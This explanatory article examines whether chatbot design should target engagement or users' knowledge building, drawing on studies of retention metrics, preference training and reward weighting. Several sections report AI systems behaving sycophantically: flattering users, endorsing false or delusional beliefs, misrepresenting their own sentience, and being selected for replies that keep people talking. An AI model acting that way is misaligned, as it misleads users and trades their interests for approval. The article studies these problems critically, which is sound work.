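# Engagement and knowledge building as design objectives for chatbots

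## What engagement and knowledge building mean for a chatbot

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. The best-known examples, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. People ask chatbots for essays, explanations of lab results and relationship advice. According to *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and mental health by Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), 700 million people use ChatGPT each week.

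Chatbot companies earn money when people return, and they train and select their models partly on what users like. Many users come because they want to understand something or decide something well. Anyone who sets a chatbot's objective has to find out whether these aims lead to the same design.

Suppose a user who wants to start a coffee subscription asks, "Is my business plan sound?" The user plans to spend $60 on advertising to win each customer, and expects to earn $5 a month from each one, before advertising costs, for eight months. One chatbot praises the branding, calls the plan well thought out and offers to write the pitch to investors. Another points out that eight months at $5 comes to $40, so the business loses $20 on every new customer, and asks where the eight-month figure came from.

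It is clear which answer leaves the user knowing more, but much less clear which one brings the user back. Praise is pleasant to read, and the offer of a pitch leads straight to another session. But some people who hear about the missing $20 will decide to consult this chatbot before they spend money.

### Kinds of engagement

Engagement is how much people use a product. The simplest measure is time spent. A company can also count the messages a user sends per session or the days per month the user opens the app. Retention is the share of users who come back after a set period. If 1,000 people try a chatbot in one week and 400 of them open it again four weeks later, four-week retention is 40%. Someone who asks one short question every Monday counts as a retained user but adds very little to time spent.

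Ratings measure something different from usage, although companies tend to read the two together. A user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or picks one of two answers shown side by side. The rating records whether the user liked an answer on reading it, usually before the consequences of following it can be seen.

These figures can move in opposite directions. A chatbot that keeps misreading a question will receive many messages from an irritated user who never returns, while one that answers it in two minutes records less time but may gain a regular user. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI writes that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the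 value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users.

So a company can stop aiming for time spent and still pursue engagement, because return visits are also engagement. They are better evidence of usefulness than long sessions. But retention rises by the same amount whether the coffee seller comes back for the investor pitch or with a repaired plan.

### Where the idea of knowledge building comes from

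Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter, who introduced the term "knowledge building" to education research, define it in their encyclopedia entry *Knowledge Building* as "the production and continual improvement of ideas of value to a community". They distinguish it from learning, which happens inside a person and changes what that person believes or can do, because knowledge building produces something public, such as a theory or a design, that other people can use, criticise and improve. First-graders who try to explain why leaves change colour are building knowledge in the same sense as scientists who study the ageing of cells, since both are working at the frontier of knowledge as they see it.

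On this account, progress means improving on what came before. *Knowledge Building*, a handbook chapter by Scardamalia and Bereiter (2006), describes a grade 5/6 class that studied gravity. Most of the pupils began by thinking of gravity as a substance inside objects, and most still thought so at the end, so they had come hardly any closer to the correct answer, that gravity is a relation between masses. But their writing had changed. They seemed less comfortable with the substance idea and more aware that other explanations existed, and one pupil asked why, if people have mass, scraps of paper do not fly across the room towards them.

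Scardamalia and Bereiter ask for talk in which people seek common understanding instead of settling for agreement. They also want learners to set goals, choose strategies and judge results themselves, which they call epistemic agency. Their software, Knowledge Forum, gives a class a shared database of notes that students can link and reorganise, with optional prompts such as "My theory" and "This theory cannot explain".

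By that standard, a chatbot that agrees with the coffee seller contributes nothing, and one that only gives a verdict leaves the seller little to do. Asking about the eight months is more useful because it directs the seller to the weak assumption, which the seller has to fix.

The original idea of knowledge building concerns communities, whereas an ordinary chat has one human in it and a transcript that usually nobody else reads. For a chatbot, knowledge building has to mean something narrower: producing, testing and improving ideas so that the user ends with better-founded understanding that holds up without the chatbot. In *Knowledge Building and Knowledge Creation*, Bereiter and Scardamalia (2014) note that a group can advance its shared knowledge while some of its members learn little, so they want separate evidence of individual learning. A person and a chatbot can likewise produce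 an excellent business plan while the person learns little, which is a reason to check the user's understanding directly.

### Four outcomes that a study can observe

Four outcomes make this narrower meaning measurable. They are an adaptation, and Scardamalia and Bereiter did not propose them as a set.

The simplest measure is accuracy of belief. A researcher asks what the user believes before and after the conversation and compares both answers with the facts. For example, the researcher could check whether the coffee seller now knows that each customer costs more than they bring in. A single right-or-wrong question would have missed most of what the pupils in the gravity class gained, so it is better to ask for the user's reasons as well.

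Calibration is the match between how confident a person is and how often that person is right. For a well-calibrated person, about 80% of the claims they feel 80% sure of are true. Accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse. Suppose a user starts out 60% sure of their answers and right on 60% of questions, and after a week with a chatbot is 90% sure and right on 70%. The user knows more than before but is now badly overconfident. Chatbots pose this risk because, as Dohnány and colleagues point out, they write with the same fluency and assurance whether or not the content is correct.

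The third outcome is willingness to look for contrary evidence. People tend to prefer information that supports what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias. A study can measure this willingness by offering users articles after the chat and counting how many they open that oppose their view. The coffee seller might look up how quickly subscribers to similar services cancel, or might read only about services that grew. More searching is not always better, since a person who doubts everything equally has not gained much.

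Unaided performance is how well a person does on a later task without the chatbot. It matters because help from a chatbot can improve a person's work without improving their ability. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) argues that a student may get a better essay from an AI system without having to work out the reasoning in it. The paper reports a classroom study in which 65 secondary-school students used either MAIKE, a chatbot that separates developing ideas from producing text, or a general educational chatbot with the same interface and language model. Because the model is the same, a difference between the groups reflects how the chatbot works with the student. To observe unaided performance, a researcher then takes the chatbot away and sets a new task, preferably some days later.

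The problem is older than chatbots. Scardamalia and Bereiter cite research from the 1980s on students who used strategies that met the demands of school tasks efficiently but kept learning to a minimum.

### How a company makes and releases a chatbot

A sequence of steps shapes how a chatbot answers, and user approval influences several of them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes most of these steps at one company.

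The company first pre-trains a network to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage but is not yet a dependable assistant. Engineers then fine-tune it on examples of ideal answers, some written by people and some by existing models.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and the company scores them. These scores, called reward signals, are used to make the model more likely to produce the kinds of response that score well. OpenAI says it tries to score whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit its published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. How much weight each signal gets shapes how the model behaves.

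Preference training relies on human judgements of which responses are better, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. If the people judging the two answers about the coffee plan choose the praise often enough, training makes praise more likely for the next plan too, whether or not its arithmetic is right. Dohnány and colleagues call this kind of problem proxy failure, in which a system gets better at a simple score that stands in for something harder to define. They compare it with treating citation counts as a measure of intellectual contribution.

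The company can also steer the finished model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's messages. Changing the prompt is much faster than retraining, which is why OpenAI used it as a stopgap when an April 2025 update made ChatGPT too agreeable.

Before release, OpenAI runs the new model through sets of test questions and safety checks, and experienced staff talk to it to judge how it behaves. The company then runs a small A/B test, in which it gives the new version to randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. OpenAI lists its measures as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. If the results satisfy the company, it extends the new version to everyone.

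Random assignment makes an A/B test good evidence about whatever it measures. In the coffee case, the test would record the thumbs-up and the return visit, but not the losses six months later unless somebody had arranged to ask about them.

Companies do state aims beyond approval. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise responses for user benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The post also states that OpenAI's models do not yet fully match the Spec, and that the Spec covers only the model, while users also interact with product features such as memory. The commitment is a statement of intent, so outsiders still need measurements to judge whether the product fulfils it.

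### Sycophancy and anthropomorphic design

Two features of chatbots bear on both goals. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users when the facts or the users' interests do not warrant it. Suppose the coffee seller answers the correction with "I'm sure it works out", and the chatbot replies that the plan is profitable after all. This is sycophantic because the user has insisted without giving any new information. Agreeing with a user who is right or praising good work is not sycophancy.

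Anthropic has tried to measure sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), it used an automatic classifier to check for a willingness to push back, hold a position under challenge, praise in proportion to merit and speak frankly. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The exact rates deserve some caution because Anthropic was evaluating its own product and using software to do it. The differences between topics suggest that an overall average can hide much higher rates in some of them.

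Anthropomorphic design covers the choices that make a chatbot seem like a person, such as having it greet the coffee seller with "I was thinking about your launch all weekend, and I'm so glad you're back." *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) identifies four features of such interaction: the system speaks in the first person about its own states, names and mirrors the user's emotions, remembers earlier exchanges, and presents what it does as care. Such design is central to companion chatbots such as Replika, which companies sell mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Users of any chatbot may form an attachment, an emotional bond that may or may not become dependence.

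Warmth and agreement often appear together, but a designer can separate them. A warm chatbot can tell the seller about the missing $20, and a curt one can approve the plan. An experiment that changes both at once therefore cannot show which of them influenced the user.

### Three possible relations between the goals

Engagement and knowledge building may support each other. A learner who quits learns nothing more from the product, and a user who gets real help has a reason to return. OpenAI takes this view of its own business, telling users, "Our goals are aligned with yours." *With a Thermomix You Lose the Ability to Cook* (2026), which compares generative AI to a kitchen machine, takes up the suggestion that AI can serve as a "sparring partner" against which learners develop and test their own ideas. Engagement and knowledge building could support each other in this kind of use.

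The goals may also be independent. Faster replies or a lower price could bring people back without changing what they know, and clearer citations could improve their beliefs without changing how often they use the chatbot.

Engagement and knowledge building may also conflict, so that raising one lowers the other. Praising a bad plan would do this if it pleased the user enough to bring them back. Giving ready answers could also do this, because a user who never learns to check a budget has to come back each time they need one checked. In that case, the user's poor performance without the chatbot would increase retention.

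Usage records alone are not enough to distinguish these. If heavy users turn out to know less, the chatbot may have hindered their learning, or people who knew less may have needed it more. An experiment could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning users to two versions of a chatbot that differ in one feature, then measuring both engagement and the four outcomes. The goals support each other for that feature if the version with higher retention also leaves people better calibrated and more capable on their own, and conflict if it makes those outcomes worse.

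Such an experiment has to count the people who quit. For example, a frank tutor might raise test scores by 10 points among students who stay with it and a flattering tutor by 5, while students who quit gain nothing. If 80% stay with the flattering tutor, the average gain among all who started is 4 points. The frank tutor beats that only if it keeps more than 40% of its students. A study that tested only the students who stayed would rank the frank tutor first even if nearly all of its students had quit.

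The length of a trial can also change whether engagement and knowledge building appear to conflict. A user may resent a chatbot's correction in the first week but rely on the chatbot by the sixth month, so a short trial could show that the two objectives oppose each other while a longer one shows that they support each other. Independence is the hardest relation to establish, because a small trial may detect no effect on knowledge only because it had too few users. The trial has to be large enough to rule out any effect that would matter to the person setting the objective.

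## Choosing a measure of success

A company that runs a chatbot can measure how much people use it without asking them, because its servers log every message and visit. These figures cost almost nothing, arrive the same day and cover every user, while surveys reach far fewer people. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) write in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that the amount of usage data exceeds the amount of survey data by orders of magnitude.

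How quickly a measure responds matters because companies decide quickly. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large online platforms, reports that the test before a launch typically runs for one or two weeks. That is long enough to see a change in visits, but a change in what users know may take months to appear.

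*Sports Agent* (2026), a paper about a chatbot that answers questions about sports data, compares usage of an older version over 30 days in July with usage of a newer one over 30 days in October. The share of users who came back exactly seven days after their first visit rose to 2.39 times its earlier level, and questions per user rose to 1.36 times. People probably found more to do with the new version. But the comparison didn't randomly assign users to versions, so a busier sporting calendar in October could explain part of the rise. The figures also don't measure whether users understood the data any better.

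Heavy use can also accompany harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines chat logs from people, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the remainder was over 50% longer. These are correlations, and people who were already absorbed may have prompted the chatbot to send such messages. Even so, a company that measured success only by conversation length would count these conversations as successes.

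### A model of impulsive and reflective users

Companies that maximise use assume that people's choices show what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan illustrate the risk with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away. A host who reasons like these companies and refills the bowl because it is empty could make things worse, whereas refilling a salad bowl is fairly safe.

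The model divides each user into two decision-makers. The impulsive side reacts to the item it has just seen, such as a post or video, and goes on to the next if the item appeals. The reflective side decides whether to visit and, when the impulsive side loses interest, whether to stay or leave. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones. They also assume that the company wants to benefit its users but can observe only their behaviour, so the problem they describe does not depend on greed. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that items do not change in character during a visit and that users can predict how much a visit will be worth to them on average.

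Four quantities determine what happens:

- Value (v) is the average benefit of an item while the reflective side is still interested.
- Span (q) is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side wants another.
- Moreishness (p) is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side, so that the user continues automatically.
- The outside option (W) is what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.

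A visit has two phases. While the reflective side is interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, each item brings a net benefit of v − W. Once it has had enough, the user still cannot leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive side. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs the user W. Adding the phases together gives:

Expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

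Expected benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away.

Some invented numbers show why usage is hard to interpret. If W is 1, v is 3, q is 0.8 and p is 0, the user sees 5 items per visit and gains 10 units of benefit. If the company finds material that holds the user's considered interest for longer, raising q to 0.875, the visit grows to 8 items and the benefit to 16. If it instead makes the material more moreish, raising p to 0.75, the visit also grows to 8 items, but the benefit falls to 7. The company sees the same increase in usage in both cases.

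Suppose the company keeps raising p because visits keep getting longer. At a p of about 0.91, the user sees 15 items and gains nothing overall. Any further increase makes the user quit altogether, which would explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting that produces the longest visits leaves the user with no net benefit.

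Moreish material tempts people to keep going, but it may also be more enjoyable on reflection, so use and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge. Use can also be a misleading measure when nobody is acting on impulse, as when someone sits through a long series of instructional videos because no short one is available. Use is a good proxy for benefit if no material is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

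The model describes feeds of posts and videos, so it needs some adjustment for chatbots. A chatbot user has to type the next message, which gives the reflective side more chances to stop than a video that plays automatically. A closing offer such as "Shall I write the pitch?" removes some of those chances. Benefit in the model also differs from knowledge building. The coffee seller might still want reassurance after careful thought, and the model would then count it as a benefit. The model also assumes that users don't change, so it leaves out people who form a habit or lose a skill.

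Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways for a company to find out which kind of product it has. It can ask users how long they meant to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. It can count visitors as well as minutes, since longer visits by fewer people are a warning sign. It can also interrupt long sessions to suggest a break, and treat many immediate departures as evidence of moreishness. OpenAI introduced such reminders in ChatGPT in August 2025, so in principle it can run this check. However, the reminder it published offers only two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so a user who wants to stop has to rate the conversation as helpful.

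### What social media companies learned

Social media companies faced this choice years earlier. Most large platforms came to rank posts mainly by how likely users were to click, comment or keep watching, which increases use. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

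People may not want to see the posts that hold their attention. To test this, Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (2023). They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They then asked each person about every tweet and whether they wanted to see others like it.

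Users preferred the ranked tweets by a very small margin, 0.06 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely the answers vary). They liked the ranked political tweets less than the alternative, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those tweets expressed much more anger. The study covered two weeks in February 2023, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The results still indicate that a measure can look acceptable on average but fail on a topic where accurate beliefs matter.

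Replacing usage with stated preferences would not solve the whole problem. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by what that person said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Such a small set of tweets may have contained little civil disagreement to keep. Even so, people may sincerely ask for less of the contrary evidence that would improve their understanding.

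A longer test can reverse the result of a shorter one. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some protections against clickbait and other low-quality posts for a randomly chosen group of users. After a month these users were viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube made the opposite change, demoting videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had overtaken that of a comparison group.

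In both cases, a two-week test would have favoured the version that lost in the long run. This is evidence that a company can sometimes raise both quality and engagement if it waits. The long-run results come from books about the companies, which give less detail than a published experiment would. The results concern continued use, and nobody tested whether the people who stayed were better informed.

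### Whether return visits escape the objection

In an August 2025 statement, OpenAI set aside time spent as a measure of success but kept return visits, which it said show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It added that people whom ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe "for the long haul", so return visits are also good for revenue. The same day, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced that weekly active users were about to reach 40% above their end-of-March level (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that by October OpenAI wanted to increase daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

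The model of impulsive and reflective users gives some support to OpenAI's use of return visits as a measure of success. In that model, a user's reflective side decides whether to visit, so a return is better evidence of benefit than extra time in a session. A company that lengthened visits in ways that harmed its users would eventually lose them.

But a user's return shows only that they expected the next visit to be worth something. The user in the invented example comes back whether each visit brings 16 units of benefit or 7. That expectation can also be wrong. A coffee seller who has heard that the plan is excellent, and has not yet lost money, has good reason to return for more advice.

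Users can prefer a chatbot that is too agreeable and return to it more often, as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, shows. OpenAI had tested several candidates for the update. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that, according to four employees, users preferred the answers of one candidate and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and withdrew it four days later, after it had endorsed harmful and delusional statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

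Unlike time spent, retention does not rise because answers are slow or rambling. But both measures can rise when a chatbot pleases people without helping them. Measuring retention over six months instead of a few days should reduce this problem, as the Facebook case suggests, but would not remove it where users never discover that the advice was bad. In its statement, OpenAI promises to measure long-term usefulness better but does not specify what it will measure.

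### When people feel that they have learned more

Time spent and satisfaction can rise even in a product designed to teach. In *Chatbots for active learning*, Hobert, Følstad and Law (2023) tested a chatbot that taught people to recognise phishing emails, fraudulent messages that try to obtain passwords or money. They randomly assigned 164 online participants to four versions, which all gave the same instructions on checking the sender's address, attachments and links.

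The least demanding version let people click through the material. Another added a multiple-choice question after each step, and a third asked people to explain what they had learned in their own words. The most demanding version asked for an explanation and then asked a follow-up question. Afterwards, everyone judged four emails and gave their reasons, for up to 8 points.

Average time with the chatbot rose from 164 seconds in the click-through version to 419 seconds in the most demanding one. People's ratings of how much they had learned also rose, from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 5. But the average test score was 6.2 in all four groups, and the people who felt they had learned most did not tend to score higher. A designer who judged the versions by session time or felt learning would have chosen the most demanding one, even though the test scores gave no reason to prefer it.

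This is weak evidence against demanding questions in themselves. Participants rated their ability to spot phishing at 4.2 out of 5 beforehand, and Hobert and colleagues suspect that many already knew too much for the test to reveal a difference. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the most demanding version could be up to about three-quarters of a point better or worse than clicking through. The test also came immediately afterward, so it could not show whether the demanding version helped people remember more a week later. The chatbot followed a script, whereas a language model could have responded to what each person wrote.

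The extra work did not measurably reduce people's willingness to use such a chatbot again. This is mildly encouraging for designers who want to ask more of users, although the researchers paid these participants, and a member of the public can close the window.

### Two versions and a minimum learning score

Suppose a company has two versions of a chatbot that helps people learn to budget. The figures below are invented. The test score is users' average score on new problems they attempt two weeks later without the chatbot.

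| Measure | Version A | Version B | Version selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent per day | 12 minutes | 18 minutes | B |
| Four-week retention | 60% | 66% | B |
| Delayed unaided test | 70% | 60% | A |

Two usage figures that agree can share the same fault, because both measure engagement. A manager who sees only these figures may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

The comparison also has to include the people who quit. If they learned nothing, and everyone started with the same average score of 40%, version A raised the average by 18 points across everyone who began with it, and version B by about 13. Version A would be ahead whatever the shared starting average, because version B's 6-point advantage in retention is too small to make up for version A's 10-point advantage on the test.

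The company could combine retention and the test into a single score, but its choice would then depend on how the two are weighted. Version A wins if a point of retention counts as much as a point on the test, but version B wins if a point of retention counts for more than about 1.7 points on the test. The data don't determine the right weighting, and a team under pressure to grow can adjust it until the version it prefers wins.

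The company can instead set a minimum learning score in advance and release the version with the highest retention among those that meet it. With a minimum of 65%, version B fails and the company releases A. At 55%, both pass and B wins on retention. At 75%, neither passes, so the company has to keep working. The minimum therefore protects learning only if the company has a good basis for the number, such as the score that similar people reach with a search engine or a textbook. It also gives the team no reward for raising the learning score above the minimum.

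### Comparing the available measures

The table compares six measures. In it, "gaming" means raising a score without giving users more of what it is meant to represent, whether a team does this deliberately or training causes it by accident.

| Measure | Cost | Delay | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Almost none | Same day | Very easy: longer answers and constant offers to continue |
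| Retention | Almost none | Days to months | Moderate: flattery, reminders, or help that leaves users unable to manage alone |
| Immediate ratings | Low, but only some users respond | Seconds | Easy: praise and a confident tone |
| Delayed ratings | Moderate, because the company has to contact users again | Weeks to months | Harder: users have seen some of the results, but may misjudge what caused them |
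| Task completion | Moderate, because someone has to define success | Minutes to days | Moderate: easy tasks, or doing all the work for the user |
| Unaided tests | High, because they need questions, participants and marking | Days to months | Hard with new problems, easy if the chatbot can drill users on known ones |

Immediate ratings caused trouble for OpenAI in April 2025, when the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, argues that the answer people want to hear about a relationship or a hard decision often differs from the one that serves them best over time. It proposes that every provider offer an optional mode optimised for users' long-term well-being. Such a mode would need a delayed measure, since a thumbs-up does not show whether an answer will serve the user well over time.

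Delayed ratings also have weaknesses. Platform staff at the workshop Cunningham and colleagues describe had trouble getting answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales, and found that small changes in wording altered the results. They also got clearer results from questions about one post than from questions about life in general. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a large change to its ranking and found no difference in general well-being. For a chatbot, "Did you act on the advice, and what happened?" is likely to be more informative than "Are you satisfied with the product?"

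Task completion is the measure closest to OpenAI's stated aim that people should leave having done what they came for. It suits a request to book a doctor's appointment. But the coffee seller's stated task may be to finish a pitch to investors, and a chatbot could complete that task perfectly while the seller still loses $20 on each customer.

*Beyond Chat* (2025), a framework for chatbots that act as coaches and companions, recommends tracking use, progress, emotional well-being and dependency together over time. One sign of dependency it lists is being less willing to look for support elsewhere, which usage logs do not show. It also lists confidence as a sign of progress in learning, but relying on confidence without a test is risky because confidence can grow faster than accuracy.

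Unaided tests are the most direct measure of knowledge building, and trials of AI tutoring rely on them. A company can limit their cost by testing only a sample of users. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a hundred people on each version of the chatbot will usually be enough to distinguish an average of 70% from one of 60%. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 25 times as many. The company should choose these people at random when they start using the chatbot and pay them to take the test even if they later stop, so that the results include those who left.

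Social media platforms already keep some users on an old version for six to twelve months to measure a change's long-term effects. A chatbot company could do the same, then test users of both versions without the chatbot's help. The questions would be hard to write because no single test can cover everything people ask a general chatbot. The company could start with a few common subjects in which answers have consequences, such as budgets or lab results, and test each person on the subject they had asked about.

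## Finding out what training and release tests reward

A company can measure success with a delayed test of learning and still release a chatbot that flatters people. By the time anyone runs that test, training has already shaped the chatbot's answers, and the company has usually used a short A/B test to choose which version to release. Training and A/B tests can favor flattery without anyone intending it, if the people who judge answers like agreement slightly too much or if pleasing replies also keep conversations going.

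### Preference data that favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a cause of sycophancy in the human judgements that companies train on. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a data set of Anthropic's, in which a person had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 then compared the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own views. From these labels the researchers estimated how much each feature influenced the choice:

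Probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is +1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are level. The weight α shows how strongly the feature counts, and σ converts the total into a probability. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. (A preference model is a second network that learns to predict people's choices, so that it can score new answers during training.)

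Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer people chose. People also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6%. This bias is small in any one comparison, but training applies it to a great many answers.

Sharma and colleagues also examined the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 misconceptions, they compared the model's scores for a persuasive answer that agreed with it and a correction. When the correction gave no explanation, the agreeing answer scored higher 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher in 45% of cases. Crowd workers without internet access also mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions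 got harder. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

Training on such a model did not make every kind of sycophancy worse. The chatbot repeated users' mistakes less often when the researchers used the model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, but more often during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Some sycophancy existed before reinforcement learning began, so preference judgements cannot be the only cause.

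### When user ratings outweigh accuracy

Companies combine several reward signals, so a bias in one of them matters only if it carries enough weight. Suppose a company scores answers to the coffee seller on a main signal, which tracks accuracy and helpfulness, and on predicted user ratings. The honest answer about the missing $20 gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on ratings. The agreeable answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings carry a share w of the weight, the totals are:

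Honest answer = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

Agreeable answer = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

| Weight on ratings | Honest answer | Agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| One third | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The agreeable answer scores higher once ratings carry more than one third of the weight, because the honest answer leads by 0.2 on the main signal and trails by 0.4 on ratings (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3). The threshold falls when the main signal separates the two answers less clearly. On a harder question, where the honest answer leads by only 0.05 on the main signal, the agreeable answer scores higher once ratings carry more than about 11% of the weight. A weighting that is safe for simple arithmetic could therefore reward agreement on a difficult medical question.

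A company can also cross the threshold without anyone deciding to. Suppose the main signal has a weight of 3. One team tests adding ratings with a weight of 1, or 25% of the total, and the honest answer still wins. Another team separately tests adding a signal for whether users continue the conversation, also with a weight of 1, and gets the same result. If this signal favours agreement as much as ratings do, adding both gives user approval 40% of the weight, and the agreeable answer wins.

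The reward shifts the probabilities of a model's answers rather than simply switching the model from one answer to the other. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the usual form of reinforcement learning, which raises the reward while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βR), where R is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours higher rewards, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

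Suppose the coffee model starts by giving the agreeable answer 20% of the time. If ratings carry half the weight, that answer's reward is 0.1 higher than the honest answer's, and training raises its share to about 40% with β at 10 and about 83% with β at 30. If ratings carry a quarter of the weight, the same values of β reduce its share to about 13% and 5%. Training harder, by raising β, therefore improves the model only if its reward favours the honest answer, and otherwise damages it.

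Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favor answers that agree with a user's false belief. They wrote prompts in which a user holds such a belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with these models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When the researchers then generated many answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest, so an average over all prompts could hide these opposite changes.

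Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its starting level, and would be 0.1 in the coffee example with equal weights. The proof assumes that software can reliably recognise agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief. They did not train a model with the penalty.

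They also suspect the problem is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because that person may share the misconception, but they have not tested this. If they are right, Sharma and colleagues' findings understate the risk of using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the crowd workers in that study judged answers to other people's mistakes.

### Sycophancy that comes before preference training

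Several recent results suggest that sycophancy has causes other than ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had published the intermediate versions. Its three tests measured whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, echoes a user's opinions, and protects a user's self-image when giving personal advice.

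Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy came from pre-training and from fine-tuning on example answers. The fine-tuning data contained 7 to 43 times as many examples as the preference data, and the data sets most closely associated with sycophancy were all fine-tuning sets.

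In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 model versions from five families. They found that base models rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every model with later training did drop answers. This conflicts with Yang and colleagues, who found that base models also gave way often. Base models have not learned to hold a conversation, so the result may depend on how researchers get them to respond.

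Neither result rules out user ratings as a cause of sycophancy. Other language models generated much of the fine-tuning data that Yang and colleagues examined, and those models had themselves had preference training, so they could have passed on a tendency to agree with users. The preference data used to train these open models also differ from the live ratings of millions of users. But a company that removed ratings from its reward could still have a sycophantic chatbot if the example answers it trained on were sycophantic.

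### Selecting replies that keep people talking

Ratings require the user to press a button, but every conversation shows whether the user kept talking. Chai is an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how its developer turned ordinary use of the app into a reward.

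They started with 50 million partial conversations and labelled the chatbot's replies automatically. Under one scheme, a reply was good if the user sent at least one or two more messages. Under another, it was bad if the user pressed the button that asks for a different reply. They trained a small language model to predict these labels. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted several replies, normally four, and the app showed the one that the small model scored highest. They did not retrain the chatbot itself.

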